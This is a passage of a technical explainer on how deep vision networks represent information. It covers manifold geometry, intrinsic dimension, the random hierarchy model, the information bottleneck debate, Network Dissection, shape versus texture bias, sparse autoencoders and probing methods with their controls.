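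Real manifolds spread a lot in some directions and little in others, so the theory uses an effective radius and an effective dimension, both calculated from anchor points. An anchor point is a point on a manifold that helps fix where the separating boundary lies. Each manifold contributes at most one, and this point changes when the other objects or the grouping change. The effective radius is the overall spread of a manifold's anchor points relative to the distance between manifold centers. The effective dimension measures how many directions that spread occupies.

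For the highest-scoring images in each category, the effective dimension in AlexNet fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20 in the last layer before the output, and the radius fell from above 1.4 to 0.8. Capacity rose from about what randomly grouped images would give at the pixel level to roughly ten times that in the last layers, with most of the increase coming late. As controls, Cohen and colleagues tested an untrained AlexNet, which showed very little improvement, and shuffled the trained network's images among the objects, which left the measures flat across layers. Capacity rose similarly in VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

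Lower dimension increased capacity more than smaller radius did. Cohen and colleagues replaced AlexNet's manifolds with balls of the same dimension and radius, which had nearly the same capacity. They then gave the balls the dimension measured at each layer but kept the radius at its pixel-level value. This reproduced 90% of the capacity in early layers and 55% in the last ones. When they instead used the measured radius and the pixel-level dimension, capacity improved only slightly.

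The steps inside a layer often have opposing effects. The rectifier usually reduces the manifolds' radius and the correlation between their centers, but it raises their dimension. Max pooling lowers the radius and dimension but usually raises the correlation. In trained networks, a sequence of convolution, rectifier and pooling consistently lowers the correlation and tends to lower the radius and dimension too. This helps explain why the architecture achieves so little with random weights.

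### Dimension rises before it falls

The effective dimension in Cohen and colleagues' measurements rose in some intermediate layers before it fell. Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, found the same rise and fall in intrinsic dimension, which is the smallest number of coordinates needed to locate a point within a set. A curve wound through a 4,096-dimensional space has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because the distance along the curve is enough to locate any point on it.

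They estimated it from the distances between activation vectors. For each image, μ is the distance to its second-nearest neighbor divided by the distance to its nearest. If the points lie evenly on a *d*-dimensional surface, at least at the scale of these distances, μ has the probability density

$$f(\mu \mid d) = d\,\mu^{-(d+1)}, \qquad \mu \ge 1$$

and the value of *d* that best fits *N* images is

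$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_i \ln \mu_i}$$

In 20 dimensions the average of ln μ is 1/20, so the second neighbor is typically only about 5% farther away than the first, a much smaller gap than on a curve.

Ansuini and colleagues applied this estimate of dimension to 14 networks from the AlexNet, VGG and ResNet families. In the VGG and ResNet networks, the estimate rose to a peak between 100 and 120, about 20% to 40% of the way through the layers, then fell to around ten at the output. (Distinguishing 1,000 categories takes at least ten yes-or-no coordinates, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.) Estimates above about 20 are lower bounds, so the true peaks may be higher. In an untrained VGG-16, the estimate stayed almost flat across the layers. In a small network trained on MNIST with shuffled labels, which it could only memorize, the dimension grew over the second half of the layers.

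Across the 14 networks, the dimension of the last hidden layer ranged from about 12 in ResNet-152 to about 25 in AlexNet, and it had a correlation of 0.94 with the error on test images. This doesn't establish that a lower dimension causes better accuracy, because the networks come from only three families, and newer and deeper members tend to be better in many ways at once.

A manifold can have a low dimension and still be curved. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, a flat subspace needed about 200 dimensions to hold 90% of the variation, while the estimate from neighbors was about 18. This gap suggests a strongly curved surface. Evidently, a manifold can stay curved and still lie on one side of a flat boundary.

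The dimension probably rises at first because early layers of image networks remove strong but irrelevant variation, such as differences in brightness, that had masked weaker variation. Ansuini and colleagues added a random amount of brightness to each MNIST image, the same for all its pixels. These differences dominated the distances between images, and the estimated dimension of the input dropped from about 13 to 3. A network trained on the altered images still reached about 98% accuracy, and the dimension of its representations rose and then fell across the layers, whereas there had been no initial rise on the original digits.

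A network of convolutions and rectifiers can stretch distances only by a limited factor, so it can't increase the true dimension of a set. The rise in estimated dimension must therefore come from what the estimator detects at the scale of the sample. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) notes that every earlier study, from image networks to language models, found estimates that vary between layers. The variation is well established, but it's risky to interpret an estimate as a count of the variables that a layer represents.

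### Why layers suit layered data

These measurements describe what trained networks do, but don't explain why it should take several layers. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) studies this with the random hierarchy model, a family of artificial tasks whose structure is fully known. Every task has *n* classes and *L* levels of rules. A class can be written as any of *m* groups of *s* high-level features. Each feature can in turn be written as any of *m* groups of *s* lower-level features, and so on down to the input, which has *s*ᴸ symbols. The features at each level come from a vocabulary of *v* symbols. The rules are random, except that no group can stand for two different things.

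Here is a small hand-picked task with two classes, two levels, groups of two and two ways of writing everything:

| Symbol | Ways to write it |
|---|---|
| class A | pq, rp |
| class B | qr, pp |
| p | ab, ca |
| q | bb, ac |
| r | cb, ba |

Comparing inputs letter by letter is a poor way to classify them. Class A can become pq, and pq can become abbb or caac, which differ at every position but belong to the same class. The inputs cbab and abab differ by a single letter, but cbab belongs to class A and abab to class B.

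It helps a lot to know that ab and ca are synonyms, meaning that they stand for the same feature. Replacing each pair with its feature shortens the input from four symbols to two, and repeating the step gives the class. Similarly, the units in InceptionV1 that respond to a dog's head facing either way treat two different patterns as one.

A learner can work out which pairs are synonyms by counting how often each pair occurs with each class. Of the 16 possible inputs in the example, those that start with cb or ba all belong to class A, those that start with bb or ac all belong to class B, and those that start with ab or ca are split evenly. These counts are enough to sort the six pairs into r, q and p, even though the only labels are A and B.

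With few training examples, chance fluctuations hide these differences. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated when they become visible. For a typical random task, the relative difference in class frequencies between non-synonyms is about (*m*ᴸ/*mv*)^(−1/2). With *P* training examples, a given pair appears with a given class about *P*/(*nmv*) times at each position, so the relative noise is about (*P*/*nmv*)^(−1/2). Setting the two equal gives

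$$P^* \simeq n\, m^L$$

For example, with *n* = *m* = *v* = 8, three levels and pairs at every level, each input has eight symbols, so there are 8⁸ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. The formula gives 8 × 8³ = 4,096 training examples. A fourth level raises the number of possible inputs to about 281 trillion, but the number of training examples needed rises only to 32,768.

The formula matched experiments over a range of values for *m*, *v*, *n* and *L*. Convolutional networks with one more layer than the number of levels in the task needed about *P*\* examples to reach a tenth of the error of random guessing. Two-layer fully connected networks needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible inputs. Depth alone wasn't sufficient, since deep networks trained in a "lazy" regime, where they don't learn new features, also did badly.

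To see whether the successful networks had learned the synonyms, Cagnetta and colleagues measured how much the activations *f* of layer *k* change when synonyms at level *l* replace each other:

$$S_{k,l} = \frac{\langle\, \lVert f_k(x) - f_k(P_l x)\rVert^2 \,\rangle}{\langle\, \lVert f_k(x) - f_k(y)\rVert^2 \,\rangle}$$

Here *P*ₗ*x* is the input *x* with every level-*l* group replaced by a random synonym, *y* is another input, and the angle brackets denote averages. The sensitivity is near 1 if synonyms are as far apart as unrelated inputs and 0 if exchanging them makes no difference. As the training set grew toward *P*\*, the sensitivity dropped along with the test error. The second layer became insensitive to synonyms at the lowest level, the third to those one level up, and so on.

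The team also built versions of the task in which no local group carries any information about the class. Deep networks stayed close to chance on these even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs, particularly with vocabularies of more than two symbols. XOR is a small example of the same difficulty, since knowing only that *x*₁ is on leaves both answers equally likely. Weights that compute XOR are easy to write down, but for tasks of this kind with many inputs, gradient-based training can fail to find a layered solution even when one exists.

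It is unclear how far this applies to photographs. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, Cagnetta and colleagues assumed three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms, which gives an estimate of about 1,000 to 30,000 training images, comparable to what modern networks need. But nobody has counted the levels or synonyms in CIFAR-10, and a fourth level would multiply the estimate by another 5 to 15. Real images also contain ambiguous parts, and their parts don't stay in fixed positions. The model is good evidence that depth and learned synonyms can make a hierarchical task feasible, but weaker evidence of how much they contribute to networks' success on photographs.

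### Do layers compress their input?

Treating synonyms alike means losing the difference between them, so one might expect networks to learn by discarding information. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, made a much stronger claim about when and why this happens. They used mutual information, which measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another:

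$$I(X;T) = \sum_{x,t} p(x,t)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,t)}{p(x)\,p(t)}$$

In the XOR network, four equally likely inputs *X* carry 2 bits. The hidden layer *T* takes one of three values, with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼, so it retains 1.5 bits about the input. The output retains 1 bit, all of it relevant. According to the information bottleneck theory, a good layer should minimize

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y)$$

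where *Y* is the correct label and β sets how much the label counts relative to compression.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small fully connected networks with up to seven hidden layers on a task with 12 binary inputs, or 4,096 possible patterns, and repeated the training 50 times from different starting weights. The layers gained information about the label during the first few hundred passes through the training data, then lost information about the input over the thousands of passes that followed. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this loss, called compression, to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which computes each weight change from a small sample of the data. They believed compression was largely responsible for the networks' ability to generalize. But when they trained on only 5% of the patterns, compression also removed information about the label and made the networks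 worse.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) tested these claims in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* and concluded that none of them holds in general. Whether a network compressed depended heavily on its nonlinear function. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby had used the hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, which squeezes every number into the range between −1 and 1. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) recounts that tanh networks compressed both on the original task and on MNIST, but none of the rectifier layers did. A linear network generalized well without compressing either. Saxe and colleagues also reproduced the compression with gradient descent on the full dataset, which removes the random sampling that was supposed to cause it.

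Part of the problem is how the information is measured. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby computed it by sorting each activation into one of 30 equal bins between −1 and 1. Suppose two inputs give a unit the sums 0.3 and 0.6. Their tanh values are 0.29 and 0.54, which fall into different bins. If training makes the weights ten times larger, the sums become 3 and 6, and both tanh values fall into the top bin, above 0.93. The measured information drops, although the two activations still differ. If all 4,096 input patterns give distinct activations, a layer measured with perfect precision retains the full 12 bits throughout training.

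*Information Bottleneck* (2021) recounts that a public response to the critique accused Saxe's group of not knowing how to estimate mutual information correctly. Better estimators didn't support the original claim. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that rectifier networks compress in some runs but not in others, sometimes before fitting the labels rather than after. The results averaged over 50 starting points showed no distinct phases. *Information Bottleneck* calculated the information exactly by studying networks whose activations can take only a limited set of values. According to *The learning phases in NN* (2022), that study found consistent compression only in the output layer.

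A narrower version of the idea has more support. When Saxe and colleagues trained networks on inputs that were only partly relevant to the task, the hidden layers compressed the irrelevant part. This happened while the networks were fitting the labels, not in a separate phase afterward, and the total information about the input could keep rising at the same time. The result is consistent with the random hierarchy model, where insensitivity to synonyms appears together with low test error.

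## Do real networks follow the order from edges to parts to objects?

Researchers found the detectors in InceptionV1 by studying its units by hand, and that is evidence from only one network. Testing whether other networks follow the same order requires counting how many units in each layer respond to colors, textures, parts or objects. Even a network with many object detectors may base its decisions on something else, such as the texture of an animal's fur.

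### Matching units to labeled concepts

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced manual inspection of units with a score that a program can compute for each one. They collected images with labels for 1,197 concepts, covering colors, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels where a concept appears.

For each unit, the program records the activations at every position in every image and finds the threshold that only the top 0.5% exceed. It then enlarges the unit's feature map to the size of the image and marks the region *M* above the threshold. If *L* is the region that carries the label, the score of unit *k* for concept *c* is their intersection over union (IoU),

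$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

where *x* runs over the images and the bars count pixels. If a unit's region covers 300 pixels, dogs cover 500 and the two share 200, the score is 200/600, or about 0.33. The unit counts as a detector for its best-scoring concept if the score is above 0.04.

Two regions of equal size pass that cutoff when they share about 8% of their pixels. But *M* contains only the strongest 0.5% of activations, so a concept that covers 5% of all pixels can't score much above 0.1, even if every marked pixel lies inside it. A useful detector can therefore have a low score. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, found one in a VGG-16 network they had trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The training labels named only scenes, such as runways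 and hangars. Unit 150 in the last convolutional layer scored only 0.09 for airplanes, yet a simple threshold on its activation separated ImageNet's airplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version of the 2017 study, gives unit counts for each layer of an AlexNet trained on scene photographs. The counts are based on short descriptions that people wrote of each unit after seeing the image patches that activated it most, not on the IoU score. The table includes only units whose description raters accepted.

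| Layer | Units described | Color | Texture | Material | Part | Object | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 45 | 53 | 2 | 0 | 22 | 4 |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 44 | 64 | 2 | 13 | 109 | 15 |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 19 | 72 | 9 | 17 | 127 | 14 |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 12 | 23 | 8 | 16 | 114 | 21 |

The color units fall from 63% of the described units to 6%, and the object units rise from 4% to 59%, so there is a real trend from simple to complex. A separate stage of parts is harder to find. Parts never exceed about 8%, and objects outnumber them in every layer. Parts may be somewhat undercounted, since a person who sees a row of dog snouts may just write "dog". VGG-16 comes closer to the textbook order. Over its last three convolutional layers, the number of object classes that match at least one unit rises from 28 to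 51, while the number of parts falls slightly, from 25 to 22.

The method can't confirm that edges come first, because its list of concepts has no category for edges or curves. In AlexNet's first layer, raters accepted only 37% of the labels that the program assigned to describable units, compared with 71% in the last convolutional layer. The order applies to a network's layers, not to the course of its training. When Bau and colleagues examined snapshots of AlexNet during training, object and part detectors began to appear in the last convolutional layer after about 10,000 steps. They found no sign that those units had been texture detectors first.

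*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) makes a more skeptical case. Even in a ResNet, the network with the most detectors in the original study, only a small fraction of units pass the 4% cutoff, and about three quarters of the concepts match no unit at all. A match also doesn't show that the network uses the unit for that concept. Bau and colleagues tested this directly in VGG-16, where the four units that mattered most for recognizing ski resorts detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. When they set the 20 most important of the layer's 512 units to zero, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 53.5% (guessing gives 50%). Accuracy over all 365 scenes barely changed.

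### Deciding by texture

A cat with the skin of an elephant is still a cat to most people. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 such images with style transfer, a method that combines the layout of one picture with the texture statistics of another. People and networks assigned each image to one of 16 categories. Shape bias is

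$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

where *n*ₛ is the number of answers that match the shape and *n*ₜ the number that match the texture. Answers that match neither drop out.

The people had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. GoogLeNet is InceptionV1, the network that assembles dog heads from parts in particular positions, yet it classified by texture in more than two thirds of these cases. It has shape detectors, but other evidence can outweigh them when the two conflict.

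ImageNet may simply not require more. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks that can't relate distant parts of an image at all. A BagNet is a ResNet-50 in which 1×1 filters replace many of the 3×3 filters, so that the receptive fields stay small. It scores each patch separately and averages the results:

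$$s_c = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} w_c \cdot f(x_p)$$

Here *f*(*x*ₚ) is the feature vector of patch *p*, *w*_c holds the weights for category *c*, and *P* is the number of patches. With patches 33 pixels wide, about 2% of the image's area, the network's top five guesses included the correct label for 87.6% of test images. With 17-pixel patches the figure was 80.5%, roughly the same as AlexNet's. Some of the local evidence lies outside the object. BagNets often recognize the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people hold the fish up for the camera.

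BagNets reach high accuracy using only local evidence, but ordinary networks may also use other evidence, so Brendel and Bethge compared the two. VGG-16 still reached 79.4% accuracy after they scrambled the images' global layout, down from 90.1%. They also masked patches one at a time and then together. In a BagNet, the effects of masking well-separated patches add up exactly. In VGG-16, the effects nearly added up for patches more than 30 pixels apart, while deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction between patches.

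The training images strongly influence whether a network relies on shape or texture. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a random painting, which makes texture useless as a clue. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, with no change to its architecture. BagNets that used patches 9 pixels wide reached only 10.0% top-five accuracy on the repainted images, compared with 79.0% for the ResNet-50.

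### Shape bias in newer tests and models

By 2025, critics were questioning the cue-conflict images themselves. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) points out that the transferred "texture" keeps pieces of contour and color and fills the background as well as the object. The human participants also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them toward shape.

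Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. They cut each image into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the squares to disrupt global shape. A 6×6 grid disrupted local shape too, and a smoothing filter that preserves edges reduced texture. The table gives the percentage of the original accuracy that remained. A vision transformer (ViT) divides an image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to combine information from all of them. CLIP is a method for training an image network to match pictures with their captions.

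| Viewer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 |
| ConvNeXt V2 (convolutional) | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 |

Shuffling creates artificial seams and resembles some of the image distortions used in modern training, so the gains in the lower rows may be partly an artifact. Burgert and colleagues also chose most of the images because a ResNet-50 classified them with high confidence.

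Part of the dispute is about the word "texture". Geirhos and colleagues count a picture packed with bottles as a bottle texture, whereas Burgert and colleagues would treat the outline of each bottle as local shape. The experimental results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. A basic ResNet-50 loses little accuracy when squares about 75 pixels wide are shuffled, but loses most of it when the squares are half that width. It apparently relies on arrangements larger than a BagNet's patches but smaller than a whole object.

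Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, also object to the ratio, because a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20%. Their replacement benchmark shows shape and texture in separate images and scores each by the average of 1/*r*, where *r* is the rank of the correct label among the network's guesses. On this measure, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 has a texture share of 0.49, which is almost balanced, compared with 0.77 on the older images. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and DINOv2, a transformer trained on images without labels, score higher on shape than on texture. Kim and colleagues validated the benchmark partly by checking that it gave the results they expected from various training methods, so results that match those expectations are weaker evidence.

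Neither kind of score shows directly that a network recognizes an object by its overall layout. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tests this with pairs of images made from the same 16 square patches. For example, the patches might form a wolf in one image and an elephant in the other. A network gets credit only if it names both, so with nine categories, random guessing succeeds on about one pair in 81.

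A ViT trained on ImageNet labels solved 23.6% of the pairs. SigLIP, which learns from captions as CLIP does, solved 77.8% with a transformer of the same size and almost the same ImageNet accuracy. A DINOv2 model solved 61.1%, and BagNets stayed near chance. Training on repainted photographs raised shape bias a lot but hardly improved this score, which suggests that the training mostly made models rely less on texture.

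Other results suggest that training with language shifts networks toward shape. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) notes that CLIP training increases shape bias in some networks, though not in convolutional ones. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard image encoders relied mostly on texture on a small cue-conflict dataset, while encoders trained with language guidance shifted toward shape. Language isn't essential, however. DINOv2 learns without it, and *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that generative models, which learn to produce images, have a much stronger shape bias than traditional convolutional classifiers.

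### More features than units

When we count detectors, we assume that each unit stands for one thing, but many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. One GoogLeNet unit, for example, responds to white ellipsoids and jets. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions.

Suppose a layer has two activations and must represent three features. It can assign them directions 120 degrees apart:

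$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

When only the first feature is present, the layer's vector is *d*₁. Its weighted sums along the three directions are 1, −½ and −½, and a rectifier turns these into 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. When the first two features are present, the results are ½, ½ and 0, so both appear at half strength. When all three are present, their vectors cancel. The scheme works only if the features rarely occur together. The first activation also changes with every feature, so it looks polysemantic when studied alone.

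A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions. It turns a layer's activation vector *x* into a longer list *z* and then rebuilds *x* from it:

$$z = \max(0,\, Wx+b), \qquad \text{minimizing}\quad \lVert x-Dz\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i$$

Each column of *D* is a candidate direction, and λ sets the penalty for using many at once. The same trade-off between accuracy and sparsity produced edges in Olshausen and Field's model, but here the input is a layer's activations instead of pixels.

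Gorton used this method to find extra curve detectors in InceptionV1 that did not appear in single units, so even the best-studied family of features was incomplete. The order from edges to curves still holds, but counting single units misses some of the features at that stage. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) used a variant that keeps only the *k* largest entries of *z*. It gives examples of features spread over more than one layer, so assigning each feature to a single layer is also a simplification.

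Individual units are still much better than random directions for finding features. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 activations of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which mixes the units but preserves all the information. The number of distinct concepts with a matching detector fell by 80%, but the network could still use the mixed activations. When the researchers retrained the layers above, accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without. Sparse autoencoders can find even better directions than the individual units.

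Researchers have since moved on to transformers, especially the image half of CLIP. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) reports that most of these autoencoders learn only from the image side, so their features lose CLIP's connection to text. The paper's method instead enforces sparsity while CLIP itself is training. The resulting features are similarly interpretable, keep the connection to text and still perform well on other tasks. Changing them can also steer a model that combines vision and language. This is better evidence that the model uses the features than a good reconstruction is, since an autoencoder can find an interpretable direction that later layers don't use.

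### How far to trust feature visualizations

Many descriptions of units start from an image that a program optimized to activate them. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), by a group that again included Geirhos, challenges the use of such images as evidence of how units respond to photographs. The group built networks with an extra path that distinguishes photographs from optimized images. The unit behaves as before on photographs, but during optimization the extra path takes over and the visualization shows whatever picture the group chose.

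Ordinary networks contain no such trick, but the group found that they still process visualizations very differently from photographs. It also proved that one can't reliably predict a unit's behavior from a visualization without strong assumptions about the network.

The best reply to this argument is to treat a visualization as a hypothesis and test it in other ways, as Olah's group did for the curve detectors. The argument is much stronger against claims that rest on visualizations alone, including many of the unit descriptions from InceptionV1's later layers.

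### Where the order holds

Convolutional classifiers broadly progress from simple features to complex ones. AlexNet and InceptionV1 both begin with detectors for edges and colors, and object detectors become more common with depth in AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG, ResNet and DenseNet. An intermediate stage of part detectors is clear in some of InceptionV1's circuits and faint in VGG-16, but part detectors don't dominate any layer of AlexNet by count. Image generators follow a different order. In one that produced pictures of kitchens, units that matched objects and parts were most common in the fifth of 15 layers, because the later layers have to turn those objects and parts into pixels.

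A network can have object detectors in a late layer without relying on the shape of the whole object. The older ImageNet classifiers mostly don't rely on it, while DINOv2 and SigLIP come much closer to doing so. Attention lets a transformer compare opposite corners of an image in its first layer, so the architecture doesn't force it to start with local features. Doshi and colleagues still found a shift from local to global information. When they restricted attention in DINOv2's middle layers to patches at most two steps away, its score on the anagrams collapsed. Blocking attention to those nearby patches instead made almost no difference.

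## How can anyone tell what state a layer encodes?

Researchers needed people to label pixels before they could count the object detectors in photograph classifiers. Labeling is much easier in games because the game's program stores the exact value of every state variable. A researcher can record a network's activations for each screen and look up the true value of a variable, such as the ball's position.

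### Fitting and scoring a probe

The researcher freezes a trained network's weights and lets it play. For every frame, they save the activation vector *h* of one layer together with the true value *y* of a state variable, such as the ball's horizontal position. On part of this data, a regression finds the weights *w* and constant *b* for which

$$\hat y = w\cdot h + b$$

comes closest to *y* on average. The remaining, held-out data show how well the probe works on frames that played no part in the fitting. Neighboring frames are nearly identical, so the split should keep whole games together. Otherwise the probe can score well on frame 101 just because frames 100 and 102 were in its training data.

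For a variable that takes many values, the usual score is R²:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

where *ȳ* is the average of the true values. Suppose the ball is at 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the probe predicts 12, 18, 33 and 37. The squared errors add up to 4 + 4 + 9 + 9 = 26. Always guessing the average, 25, gives 225 + 25 + 25 + 225 = 500. R² is therefore 1 − 26/500, or about 0.95.

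A perfect probe scores 1 and the constant guess scores 0. A negative R² means the probe's errors are larger than those of the constant guess. If the probe places every ball 20 pixels too far to the right, R² is 1 − 1,600/500 = −2.2, even though the predictions rise and fall exactly with the true positions. This can happen when a researcher fits a probe on one level of a game and tests it on another, where all the activations are a little higher. The layer may still encode the variable even though the probe has failed.

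For yes-or-no variables, accuracy can be misleading. If an enemy is in view in 10 of 100 frames, a probe that always answers "no" is 90% accurate. F1 avoids this by combining precision, the share of "yes" answers that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases that the probe finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

A probe that outputs "yes" for 12 frames, 8 of them correctly, has a precision of 0.67, a recall of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.73. The probe that always outputs "no" has no true positives, so its F1 is 0.

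### How can a layer help if it adds no information?

A probe often predicts a variable better from a later layer than from the pixels, as if the network had added information. But a layer computes its output only from its input, so it can't. The data processing inequality expresses this in terms of mutual information. If *X* is the input and *H* is a layer computed from it, then

$$I(H;Y) \le I(X;Y)$$

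for any variable *Y*. (For a recurrent network, *X* is everything the network has received so far.) To explain why later layers still do better, Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as rows of hexadecimal digits. The digits contain all the information in the picture, but nobody could use them in time to run away.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this idea into a definition. Choose a family 𝒱 of allowed predictors, such as all linear classifiers. The uncertainty that remains about *Y* after seeing *H* is the lowest average error, measured as a negative log probability, that any predictor *f* in the family can achieve:

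$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid H) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\; \mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[h](y)\big]$$

The usable information is the reduction in uncertainty compared with seeing nothing:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(H\to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid H)$$

The XOR network from earlier shows how usable information differs from mutual information. The two inputs determine XOR completely, so their mutual information with it is 1 bit. But a linear classifier can do no better with those inputs than give both answers a probability of one half, so they carry no usable information about XOR. In the hidden layer, a linear classifier can separate the two answers perfectly, so the usable information rises to 1 bit. If 𝒱 allows every possible predictor, usable information is the same as mutual information and no layer can increase it. If 𝒱 contains only linear regressions with a fixed amount of noise, usable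 information equals R² multiplied by the variance of *Y*.

A linear probe measures how much of a variable a linear predictor can recover from a layer. This is a natural choice for neural networks because every unit in the next layer also starts by computing a weighted sum. However, a low score doesn't prove that the information is missing. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes.

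### Controls

A probe's R² of 0.95 means little until we know what a probe would score without the network's learned features. Each common control tests a different explanation for a good score.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Always guess the most common value or the average | The variable hardly changes |
| Probe the raw input | The variable was already easy to decode |
| Probe the same network before training | The architecture is enough, without learning |
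| Shuffle the labels | The fitting procedure finds patterns in noise |
| Assign random but consistent labels (control task) | The probe memorizes an answer for each familiar input |

Probes can do surprisingly well even on untrained networks, as Alain and Bengio found with handwritten digits. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews several language studies with the same result.

The raw-input control has a weakness. Suppose a probe on the pixels can identify every room in a game except two that look alike, while one layer distinguishes only those two. The layer's probe will score lower than the pixel probe, although the layer provides exactly what the pixels alone don't. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the probe both the baseline *B* and the layer *H*, and subtracting the score it gets from the baseline alone:

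$$\text{score}([B;H]) - \text{score}([B;0])$$

In the language model RoBERTa, this method showed that information about parts of speech lasted into much deeper layers than the ordinary comparison had suggested. The later layers had lost only information that the input already provided.

Shuffling keeps the mix of labels but breaks their connection to the activations. For regression, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) repeats the shuffle ten times and reports 1 minus the ratio of the real error to the average shuffled error. But shuffling can't reveal the memorization described above, where a probe benefits from having seen frames 100 and 102, because neighboring frames have unrelated labels after the shuffle.

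A control task keeps that kind of structure. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict the part of speech of each word from ELMo, an early language model. For the control, they gave every distinct word one of the 45 possible labels at random and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. In a game, one could do the same with rooms. The only way to succeed is to recognize the word or room and memorize its label. They defined

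$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. The larger probe could memorize almost any labeling, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence of what ELMo encodes.

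Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% to 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 to 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognize from the first layer, and that the probe uses word identity as a shortcut.

The choice of control task depends on which shortcut a probe is likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests whether replacing a language model's activations with states from its reasoning can help it succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could predict success from position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position.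 A game study could use the same controls for the time since the game began, which predicts the score, the number of enemies left and many other variables.

There is also some doubt about what control tasks measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaces the separate classifier with prompts to the language model. This method scored 74% on a control task, although other tests suggested it relied on the model's knowledge. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels, since the model's own representations may help too.

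### Why large probes are hard to interpret

If a layer keeps all the information in its input, a large enough probe can learn any task that the input allows. The probe is then a second neural network that computes the answer itself. If it can calculate the ball's speed from two positions, its success doesn't show that the first network calculated speed.

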